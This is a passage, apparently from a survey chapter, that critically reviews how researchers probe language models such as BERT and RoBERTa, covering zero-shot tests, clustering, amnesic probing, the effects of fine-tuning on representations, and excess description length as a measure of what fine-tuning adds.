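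Li and colleagues proposed a prompting method as a replacement for probes. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or phrase to label, and added a new output symbol for each label. They also placed up to 200 artificial words before the text, whose vectors could be adjusted in training. On the pretrained model, this method was more accurate than a multilayer probe on all five tasks they tried, by 0.3 points on parts of speech and 5.4 on entities. On a copy with random weights, it did no better than always guessing the most common label on entities and semantic roles, while the multilayer probe beat that baseline by about 20 points on each.

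Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns much less on its own than a probe does. But they acknowledge that the prefix is still trained and at least learns which label is most common. They also suggest that the prefix works by modifying the network's computation at each step, which random weights would disrupt. If so, the poor result on the copy with random weights doesn't show how much the prefix learns in a pretrained network. The method's high accuracy on random tags in the pretrained model suggests that the prefix can learn a lot.

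### oLMpics

A model can fail a zero-shot test because of the wording, even if pretraining taught it the skill. If it succeeds after training, it may have learned the skill from the labels. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) combines the two kinds of test and adds controls. It has eight reasoning tasks, one of which is to compare two people's ages. A typical item begins "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age" and gives the speaker's age as 35. The model chooses between "younger" and "older".

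1. They first tested each model without training.
2. They then trained it on between 62 and 4,000 examples and plotted its accuracy at each size. The representations stayed frozen, and only the small network that converts them into word scores changed. In effect this is a multilayer probe that starts from pretrained weights. The training ages were 43 to 120 and the test ages 15 to 38, so memorising particular ages couldn't help.
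3. They repeated the training with almost all the language removed. An item became "24 ___ 55", with "blah" standing for "older" and "ya" for "younger".
4. In a milder control, they replaced only key words, such as "age" and "than", with nonsense.

If accuracy stays the same without the language, the model's knowledge of language can't explain that accuracy. The next table gives results in percent. The average over all training sizes gives more weight to the smaller ones, so it favors fast learning, much as online codelength does. The last two columns show how many points this average loses under each control.

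| Model | Untrained | Average | Best | Loss without language | Loss with nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 | 31 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 | 13 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Context-free vectors | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa-large could already do the task before being trained on it. The version of BERT-large pretrained to predict whole hidden words started at 70% and kept most of its accuracy when the language was removed, so it probably learned part of the task from the training examples. Both models reach 100% with enough training, so comparing only their best scores would miss this difference.

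The size of the loss is harder to interpret. The control without language also requires a model to learn two new answer words, "blah" and "ya", and RoBERTa-large stayed at chance even though the input still contained the numbers. Some of its 51-point loss may therefore reflect difficulty learning those words rather than reliance on language.

RoBERTa-large's ability was also narrow. It scored 76% when the sentence gave years of birth, where the larger number belongs to the younger person. When Talmor and colleagues put typical ages into the same sentence, as if someone had been born in the year 21, accuracy fell to 12%. The model apparently treated the larger of these numbers as the older person's, regardless of the wording.

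A task about frequency gave the opposite result. Models had to complete statements such as "rhinoceros ___ have fur" with one of five words from "never" to "always". Without training on the task, they scored 10 to 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. Training raised their best scores to 53 to 57%, but the context-free baseline reached 56%, and removing the language lowered the models' scores by at most 8 points. The training examples could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. On half of the eight tasks, every model did poorly compared with the controls.

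Talmor and colleagues' zero-shot tests did use some labels, because they tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across models. Choosing a phrasing this way is a much weaker form of training than fitting thousands of weights, but it can still favour phrasings that succeed by luck.

### Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores as bounds

In *COPEN*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose using a model's zero-shot and fine-tuned scores as lower and upper bounds on what it knew before fine-tuning. The zero-shot score may be too low because the wording of the prompt can hide some of the model's knowledge. The fine-tuned score may be too high because the model may also have learned from the training data.

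Their benchmark tests knowledge of concepts. In one task, a model judges whether statements such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" are true. In a harder version, the model must judge a property correctly for every concept in a chain, such as horse, mammal and animal. Raising young on milk is true of horses and mammals but not of animals in general. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Statements, zero-shot | Statements, fine-tuned | Chains, zero-shot | Chains, fine-tuned |
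|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 49.4 | 68.1 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 49.2 | 72.0 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 | 51.5 | 70.4 | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 52.2 | 68.2 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| BART | 48.7 | 68.2 | 20.6 | 16.7 |
| T5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

On single statements, the scores are in the expected order. On chains, the supposed lower bound is higher than the upper bound for four of the six models. With only 102 chains, each reversal amounts to three to five chains and could be noise. But neither bound is guaranteed even with unlimited test data.

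The lower bound fails if a model can succeed without the knowledge in question, as with Italian names in LAMA. This may also have happened with the chains. Without training, most models were close to chance on single statements but did two to three times as well as guessing on chains. A model that always answered "true" would be right on every chain in which the property holds throughout, and this may account for much of the chain score.

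The upper bound fails if fine-tuning doesn't bring out everything the model learned in pretraining, for example because it adapts the model to patterns in the training set. Trained prompts can have this problem even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the hand-written template for "capital of" was right 73.8% of the time and OptiPrompt's trained prompt only 56.7%. When a model does much better after fine-tuning, the scores before and after still give a rough range for what it learned in pretraining, but they don't show whether fine-tuning brought out existing knowledge or added it.

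### Methods without a trained classifier

Zero-shot tests show which words a model predicts, but not how it relates the words in a sentence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, studied this in BERT without training anything. To measure how much "blind" affects "love" in "love is blind", they hide "love" and record the vector BERT computes at its position. They then hide "blind" as well and record the vector at the same position again. They use the distance between the two vectors as the measure.

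Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of effects, and a standard parsing algorithm uses the table to build the dependency tree with the largest total effect. On sentences of up to ten words, the method found the correct head for 58.6% of words. Attaching each word to the next one scored 49.5%, and the same method on a copy of BERT with random weights scored 16.9%. On a set of 1,000 sentences without the length limit, the three scores were 41.7%, 35.0% and 10.2%. Wu and colleagues supplied the top word of each tree in all the tests, which slightly raised every score.

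The low score of the random copy shows that the trees don't come from BERT's architecture alone. But the margin over linking neighbouring words is modest, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the relations they recovered are simple and local. Part of the shortfall comes from annotation conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the annotators chose "Sunday". When the scoring ignored the direction of links, the score on the longer sentences rose to 52.1%, against 39.9% for linking neighbours.

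Hewitt and Manning's trained probe recovered 79.8% of undirected links from BERT-base, though on different sentences. Some of the difference in scores may come from syntax that the probe learned from its labels, and some may come from syntax that BERT represents but that hiding words doesn't reveal. A method without training therefore can't by itself show how much a trained probe learned.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, keep the labels but replace the classifier with clustering. They were concerned that results depend on the choice of classifier and vary between training runs. In one of their tasks, training runs of the same classifier differed by about 8 points.

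DirectProbe starts by treating every labelled example as its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. A cluster includes all the space between its points. If each label has a single cluster when no more merges are possible, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. If a label still has several clusters, its examples lie in separate regions.

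On a task with 17 part-of-speech tags, DirectProbe found exactly 17 clusters in BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo, but 1,487 in RoBERTa-large. The RoBERTa-large figure exaggerates the difference, because a linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of that model's training examples. A few badly placed words must have blocked many merges.

Counting clusters doesn't remove the confound either. If there are fewer examples than numbers in each vector, flat boundaries can separate almost any labelling, including a random one. So finding one cluster per label is evidence about pretraining only if an untrained network or random labels would give a different result.

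### Probes and direct tests compared

Two studies from 2026 ran probes and direct tests on the same tasks. Much like Li and Kim, Wang and colleagues asked whether language models represent grammaticality separately from probability, but Wang and colleagues made their training examples automatically. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on the vector at the last position to distinguish the original sentences from the damaged ones.

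They tested this probe on examples written or selected by people, which contain subtler errors such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The probe beat the model's own probabilities on three English benchmarks, whereas a probe that had learned only to recognise scrambled text should do badly on such examples. The probabilities did better than the probe on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in plausibility, so the probe wasn't just detecting how likely a sentence was.

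The English probe also worked on other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities. On Chinese minimal pairs, the probe was 75% accurate, compared with 62% for probabilities. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probabilities were more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Probabilities work best on minimal pairs because the two sentences have so much else in common.

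In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with prompts on two kinds of analogy. In the narrative task, the model had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. In the rhetorical task, it had to find phrases in a Latin sermon by Augustine that parallel a given phrase, as "life might die" parallels "satiety might thirst".

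They scored the rankings by mean average precision. For each correct candidate, this measure takes the share of candidates ranked at or above it that are correct, then averages the shares. If the two correct candidates are ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Method | Narrative | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting Llama models | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
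| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the open Llama models encode rhetorical parallels but can't use this information when prompted. Ranking phrases by the similarity of their vectors, with no training, reached 0.89, so probe training doesn't explain the high score.

Position in the text is a more serious problem. Parallel phrases in a sermon are usually close together, and ranking candidates only by their distance from the given phrase scored 0.98, better than any probe on the vectors alone. The model computed its vectors from the whole sermon, so neighbouring phrases may have similar vectors even if they aren't parallel. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this cue. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 therefore probably overstates how much the Llama models encode about rhetoric but fail to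 express. On the narrative task, where the candidates were separate stories and distance couldn't help, probing and prompting the Llama models gave nearly the same score.

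## Probing models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers also use probes to find out what fine-tuning changes. They probe a pretrained model for a property, fine-tune the model on a task, freeze it again and train a new probe of the same kind on the new representations. If the probe's score rises, they may conclude that fine-tuning added knowledge of the property, and if it falls, that fine-tuning removed it.

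Comparing probes on the model before and after fine-tuning partly cancels out what they learn from their labels, since both have the same design and training examples. The cancellation is incomplete because some representations make memorising easier than others. A change in the score shows only that the property has become easier or harder for this kind of probe to extract from the vectors it receives. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, a fine-tuned model that still gives every sentence a distinct representation has lost no mutual information, however far the score falls. If the score stays the same, fine-tuning may have left the property unchanged, or the test may be too insensitive to detect the change. Neither a changed nor an unchanged score shows whether the model uses the property.

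### Gains that better pooling can match

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on four tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Before and after fine-tuning, they trained linear probes at every layer on three of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, including detecting swapped neighbouring words.

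They made sentence vectors in two ways. For one, they took the vector of a marker that these models place before every text, the same vector that the output layer reads during fine-tuning. For the other, they averaged the vectors of all the words. The table gives the change in accuracy on swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over the lower and upper layers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Marker, layers 0–6 | Marker, layers 7–12 | Average, layers 0–6 | Average, layers 7–12 |
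|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CoLA | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| BERT | SST-2 | −1.0 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | −2.4 | −7.2 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | CoLA | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ALBERT | SST-2 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

Most of the change is in the upper layers. The gains after fine-tuning on CoLA mostly disappear when the probe uses the average vector instead of the marker's, so they are weak evidence that judging grammar taught the models about word order. The marker's vector after fine-tuning also rarely beat the average vector of the original pretrained model. Much of the information was therefore already there, spread over the sentence, and fine-tuning seems to have collected it in the one vector that the output layer uses.

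The attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, fit this explanation. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA through the marker's vector, its attention spread over more words in the last three layers, but its attention changed little when they used the average instead.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to interpret. To see how much the representations had changed, Mosbach and colleagues attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models. Word prediction had become worse, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. Restoring the pretrained versions of the last layers showed that changes in those layers caused most of the decline. They could not tell whether fine-tuning had removed the information about word order or only made it inaccessible to a linear probe.

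### Where in the network the changes fall

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. They then ran eight edge probing tasks. Fine-tuning changed the scores by −2.9 to +4.4 points, while replacing BERT's weights with random ones lowered them by 6 to 41 points. The largest gain was on constituents after training on parsing, as one would expect because the two tasks are closely related.

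Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its linguistic knowledge. They describe the changes in probing scores as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, but several changes are at least three times as large. Their main probes could also combine all of BERT's layers, as Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) point out in *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* Such a probe can recover information from the lower layers even if the upper layers have lost it.

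To locate the changes without a probe, Merchant and colleagues took 5,000 word tokens and measured how similar each pair's vectors were in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, where a correlation of 1 means fine-tuning kept the same pattern. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. After SQuAD, the layers up to the seventh stayed close to the original, and after parsing, the differences began at layer 4 or 5.

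They also repeated the fine-tuning with the lower layers frozen. Performance on MNLI fell clearly only when they froze even the last two layers, and performance on SQuAD did so only when three or fewer layers could change. Parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen, although structural probes recover much of the syntax tree from pretrained BERT. In a final test, the models fine-tuned on MNLI and SQuAD had changed much more on text from those datasets than on sentences from Wikipedia, so probes trained on other text may underestimate what fine-tuning did.

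The pattern also depends on the model. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, probed each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet separately. After fine-tuning on most tasks, BERT kept its accuracy on parts of speech and phrases up to layer 9. In the other two models, accuracy began to fall at about layer 5. In the worst cases, it had dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet by the top layer, though their best layers lost less than 2%.

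Durrani and colleagues then ranked the individual numbers in the vectors by their weight in a probe that read all layers, and trained new probes on only the most useful or least useful 5%. Before RoBERTa was fine-tuned, a probe on the least useful 5% identified parts of speech with 95.3% accuracy. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a probe on the least useful 5% reached only 60.4%, while one on the most useful 5% still reached 95.6%. The information had become concentrated in fewer numbers. In BERT it stayed widespread, and probes on the least useful 5% reached at least 93.9% after fine-tuning on each task.

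Removing RoBERTa's bottom six layers reduced its MNLI accuracy from 86.4% to 61.6%, while removing the top six reduced it only to 84.4%. Durrani and colleagues attribute the difference to the linguistic knowledge in the lower layers. But removing those layers also takes away everything else they compute and gives the upper layers inputs unlike any they received in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of linguistic knowledge.

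Durrani and colleagues also suggest that some tasks need linguistic knowledge more than others, because the upper layers preserved it after fine-tuning on tasks such as RTE and MRPC but lost it after SST-2 and MNLI. Dataset size could explain this equally well, since RTE and MRPC have about 2,500 and 3,600 training examples, while SST-2 has 67,000 and MNLI has 393,000.

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) tested the effect of dataset size directly in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* by fine-tuning BERT-base on subsets of each dataset. In the last layer of the pretrained model, a linear probe for swapped words had an accuracy of 83.2%. The next table shows how many points that accuracy changed after fine-tuning.

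| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change, full | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |

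The number of updates to the weights seems to matter more than the variety of examples. After BERT was fine-tuned for one pass over the full QQP dataset, the probe scored 73.3%. It scored almost exactly the same after an equal number of updates on only 7,000 examples. After five passes over the full dataset, the score fell to 54.1%, close to chance.

Mehrafarin and colleagues advise against comparing tasks whose datasets differ greatly in size. They also suggest that different tasks leave models with almost the same linguistic knowledge when the datasets are equal in size. This contradicts their own results, in which fine-tuning on 7,000 examples of CoLA raised the probing score by 6.1 points and fine-tuning on 7,000 examples of MNLI lowered it by 8.8.

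These experiments all used models of BERT's generation, usually fine-tuned on one narrow task at a time. Developers now fine-tune much larger models to follow instructions on many tasks at once, and the changes may be distributed differently in those models.

### How fine-tuning moves labels apart

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, used their DirectProbe method to study the geometry behind such changes. In the last layer of a two-layer BERT, separating words by part of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning on that task and 20 afterward. In BERT-base, most tasks already had one cluster per label before fine-tuning, and a linear classifier could already separate them. Fine-tuning still pushed these clusters further apart.

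Fine-tuning on one task can also push another task's labels closer together. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with the meanings of prepositions, such as time in "in May" and place in "in Paris". A probe on pretrained BERT-base identified one kind of preposition meaning with 87.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning on that task raised the accuracy to 89.6%, and fine-tuning on a closely related one raised it to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech lowered the accuracy to 83.2% and moved all 40 meanings closer to their nearest neighbours. Part-of-speech tagging gives prepositions a common label, which encourages the model to group them together.

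Flat boundaries could still separate the 40 meanings after this fine-tuning. Accuracy on new examples fell because the gaps between the meanings had narrowed, so a lower probing score doesn't necessarily mean the model has erased the distinction. Even in the upper layers, the distances between labels after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances, so much of the pretrained arrangement remained.

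Better separation of the training examples doesn't always carry over to new ones. In a four-layer BERT, fine-tuning on preposition meanings lowered accuracy on that task from 86.3% to 85.1%. The correlation between training-set and test-set distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest for that model. Zhou and Srikumar found only one such case and don't claim to know its cause.

### Better answers with the same coreference score

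Ray Choudhury and colleagues used question answering to test whether fine-tuning that makes a model much better at a task also improves its scores on probes for the skills the task requires. They first fine-tuned BERT-base on four general datasets and ran edge probes on the output of its top layer joined to that of its first layer. The coreference score was 81.2 before fine-tuning and 80.2 to 82.3 afterwards. When they replaced the correct answers in two of the datasets with random noun phrases, the coreference score fell only to about 79, while the score for semantic roles fell from 81 to between 74 and 75.

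A model might answer many of these questions without coreference, so the researchers turned to Quoref, a dataset whose questions are designed to require it. In one passage, a hitman called Frankie is preparing a murder, and "he goes to purchase a revolver". The model has to give the first name of the person who buys the revolver, which requires connecting "he" with Frankie.

Two versions of BERT were compared, one frozen with only a small output layer trained on top, and the other fine-tuned in full. Their answers were scored by F1, computed from the words each answer shared with the correct one.

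| Measure | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Quoref answers, F1 | 10.2 | 69.5 |
| Quoref answers, exact matches | 5.4% | 65.6% |
| Quoref answers after filtering out shortcuts, F1 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Coreference probe, F1 | 81.7 ± 1.7 | 83.1 ± 0.7 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that the output layer is too small to hold knowledge of coreference. They conclude that the fine-tuned BERT must encode more of it and that the probe fails to detect the improvement. But pretraining may already have taught BERT the coreference it needed, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to find and mark answers. Freezing BERT cut performance by 50 to 70% on the general datasets as well. The frozen model's low score on Quoref may therefore show that a small output layer can't answer questions from BERT's original vectors, regardless of how much information about coreference they contain.

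The fine-tuned model may also have learned shortcuts. One of the researchers' filters guessed the expected answer type and picked a name of that type from the sentence most similar to the question, which solved 6.3% of the questions. When another filter replaced the passage's pronouns with random strings, the fine-tuned model still answered 55% of all questions correctly, which suggests that most of its success didn't depend on resolving pronouns. Ray Choudhury and colleagues doubt that this filter is sound, and coreference also includes links between names and descriptions. Even so, from their figures, only about one question in seven both survived this filter and was answered correctly by the fine-tuned model.

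Another possible explanation is that the probe may learn enough coreference from its labels to hide a difference between the two models. Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose not to use codelength to check this, citing evidence that codelength changes little with fine-tuning and that, on coreference, it is similar for trained and random models.

Their own explanation is that the probing dataset is biased. A rule that memorises the training labels and guesses at random on new items scored 78.1 on coreference, only three points below BERT. If memorisation can solve most test items, an improvement on the rest will hardly affect the total score. They separated the two groups, but the best fine-tuned model had gained more on the items memorisation could solve (4.5 points) than on the harder ones (0.5).

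They then separated the items by label. About 78% of the pairs don't corefer, so a probe can score well by usually answering "false". The best fine-tuned model gained 13.3 points on pairs that corefer and lost 1.2 on the others. The best results came from models trained on Quoref, which fits the idea that these models had learned something about coreference.

This is the best evidence for their view, but it isn't conclusive. A probe that answers "true" more often will score higher on the first group and lower on the second, even if the vectors are no better. Since the pairs that corefer are much rarer, the two changes combine to an overall gain of only 1.9 points, about the size of the margin of error. AUROC would help to distinguish better vectors from a shifted threshold between "true" and "false", because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The experiment shows that a large gain on a task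 need not raise the probing score for a skill the task seems to need, but it doesn't show whether BERT learned that skill in fine-tuning.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

A probe can also find a property that is useless for the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained several sentence models on a version of MNLI that kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help these models choose an answer, because it was the same in every example. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

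Probes for tense did almost equally well after ordinary training and after training on past-tense pairs. With a model that averages the states of a recurrent network, they scored 82.9% and 82.8% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for probes of whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The control wasn't perfect, since the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, but a few errors are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

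Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which a separate procedure had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from between 75 and 84% to between 60 and 63%. This was still above chance, and it again made little difference whether the training data varied in tense. They conclude that models encode properties incidentally. Some of the remaining accuracy may require no learning, since untrained networks also preserve information about words.

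In one artificial task, a model decided whether two strings of letters started with the same letter, "a" or "b". A "c" was inserted into half of the strings at random, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse when the model's vectors were smaller, which suggests that a model with spare capacity keeps details it doesn't need.

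Probing scores can help predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used three probes to predict the performance of 25 models on six tasks. Their errors were about 40 to 80% smaller than when they used random numbers as predictors. However, they chose the three probes from 84 candidates, which allow more than 95,000 combinations, so some combinations would fit 25 models well by chance. Twenty of the models were deliberately damaged copies, and damage can lower both probing and fine-tuning scores, so the correlation doesn't show that fine-tuned models use the probed properties.

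### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for word prediction in pretrained BERT-base.

Their method first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. If the classifier relies on a single direction w of length 1, the method replaces each vector h with

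h − (w·h)w

Subtracting (w·h)w from h removes the component of h along w. For example, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product w·h is 2, and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is zero. Other directions may still encode the property, so the method trains a new classifier on the new vectors and repeats the process until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the resulting vectors.

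Any damage to the vectors could make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In another control, they gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the drop. The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 numbers.

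| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
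| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

BERT's output layer clearly uses part-of-speech information, since removing it does far more damage than removing random directions. The output layer doesn't use phrase boundaries, although a probe can identify them with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Earlier layers may still use them. Across the six properties, probing accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property (0.085), though six cases are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

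Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels matter, but their evidence is weak. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the vector, and removing the same number at random did almost as much harm.

Accuracy was 94% in this experiment because the model could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, accuracy started at 57%. It fell to 33.3% when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech, but only to 54.6% when they removed random directions, so BERT also uses part-of-speech information when it has to infer the word from context. Accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they removed dependency-label information or random directions, so this comparison provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

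The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, so later non-linear steps might still recover the property. It can also remove anything that correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Restoring the property helps to check for this, but it involves retraining the output layer, which may also let the model compensate in new ways. In a separate test on vectors with nothing removed, adding the property and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

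None of the before-and-after studies above removed a property in this way. A test on Quoref could remove coreference information from the fine-tuned model, separately remove the same number of random directions, and compare how much worse the model's answers get in each case. If they got worse by about the same amount, the model would probably be relying on something other than the coreference information that a linear probe can find.

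## Measuring what fine-tuning adds to a model

A probe can show that a property has become easier to read after fine-tuning, but not whether the training examples taught the model an ability or elicited one it already had. To tell these apart, some researchers measure how much information the model learns from the examples. If a model becomes good at a complicated task after learning only a few bits, most of the ability must have come from elsewhere, presumably pretraining.

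Informal versions of this argument are common. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and attributes the result to a reasoning ability already present in the pretrained weights. But 1,000 examples can contain a lot of information. Suppose each example is a worked solution of 5,000 words, and encoding a word during training takes on average 0.1 bits more than encoding it with the fully trained model. The model would then have learned about 500,000 bits.

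### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues count these bits with the online code, in which a model trained on the earlier labels encodes the next ones. Voita and Titov trained a new probe as the encoder, while Donoway and colleagues train the language model itself, starting from its pretrained weights.

A training program already records the loss on each example, so the researcher only has to add up the losses from the first pass through the data, each taken before the model trains on that example. Training can continue for more passes, after which the researcher measures the final model's loss on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

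EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode label i before the model trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the average number of bits the final model needs for a new label.

Suppose the training data are 100 questions with four options each. A model that assigns equal probability to all four options needs 2 bits to encode each label. If its final loss is 0.2 bits per label, it would need 20 bits to encode 100 new labels. The table shows two ways the model might reach that loss, and a third case in which the labels are random.

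| Course of training | Bits for the training labels | Bits for 100 new labels | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels take 2 bits each and the rest take 0.2 | 23.6 | 20 | 3.6 |
| The cost falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| The labels are random | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With random labels, the model may memorise all 100 answers on later passes, but this doesn't help it answer new questions. Blier and Ollivier's earlier measure subtracts the final model's codelength for the training labels, which could be 0 bits after memorisation, giving a difference of 200 bits. EDL, by contrast, counts only learning that carries over to new examples. It would be positive in Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word type has a random label that remains correct when the word appears again.

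EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse. It equals the sum of ℓᵢ − L over all examples, and on average each term compares the model at one point in training with the final model. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or positive on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no update is expected to raise the loss on new examples. Memorisation or too high a learning rate can break the second condition. A model that has memorised random labels may become overconfident and need 3 bits for each new label, which would make EDL 200 − 300 = −100 bits. The claim that random labels give an EDL near zero regardless of training effort therefore holds only if training stops before this happens.

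EDL also depends on how the model is trained. Most training programs update the weights once per batch of examples. With batches of 50, the first 50 labels take 2 bits each even if a single update is enough to learn the task. The total is then 100 + 10 = 110 bits and EDL is 90, the same as for the model that learned gradually. A low learning rate can have a similar effect. Comparing EDL between models is therefore meaningful only if the models are trained with the same procedure, as Donoway and colleagues recommend.

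### Why eliciting should take fewer bits

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to explain the expected difference between eliciting and teaching. In one, called hypothesis collapse, a language model can already respond in several ways and only has to identify which one the task calls for. For example, it could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2".

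Suppose a model has four equally likely rules for answering multiple-choice questions, and each rule picks a different option on the first training question. The first label takes 2 bits to encode and leaves only one possible rule. If that rule is always right, later labels take no bits. EDL is 2 bits whether the model trains on one question or 1,000, but the model can save up to 2 bits on every new question.

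They also argue that a yes/no label can provide many bits of information about the rule. A surprising label can, but the average label can't. Suppose one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". A "yes" identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it has only a one in eight chance of occurring, and a "no" provides just 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. No yes/no label can average more than 1 bit, so ten labels can tell apart at most 1,024 rules. That is more than enough if the model only has to choose among a few abilities it already has.

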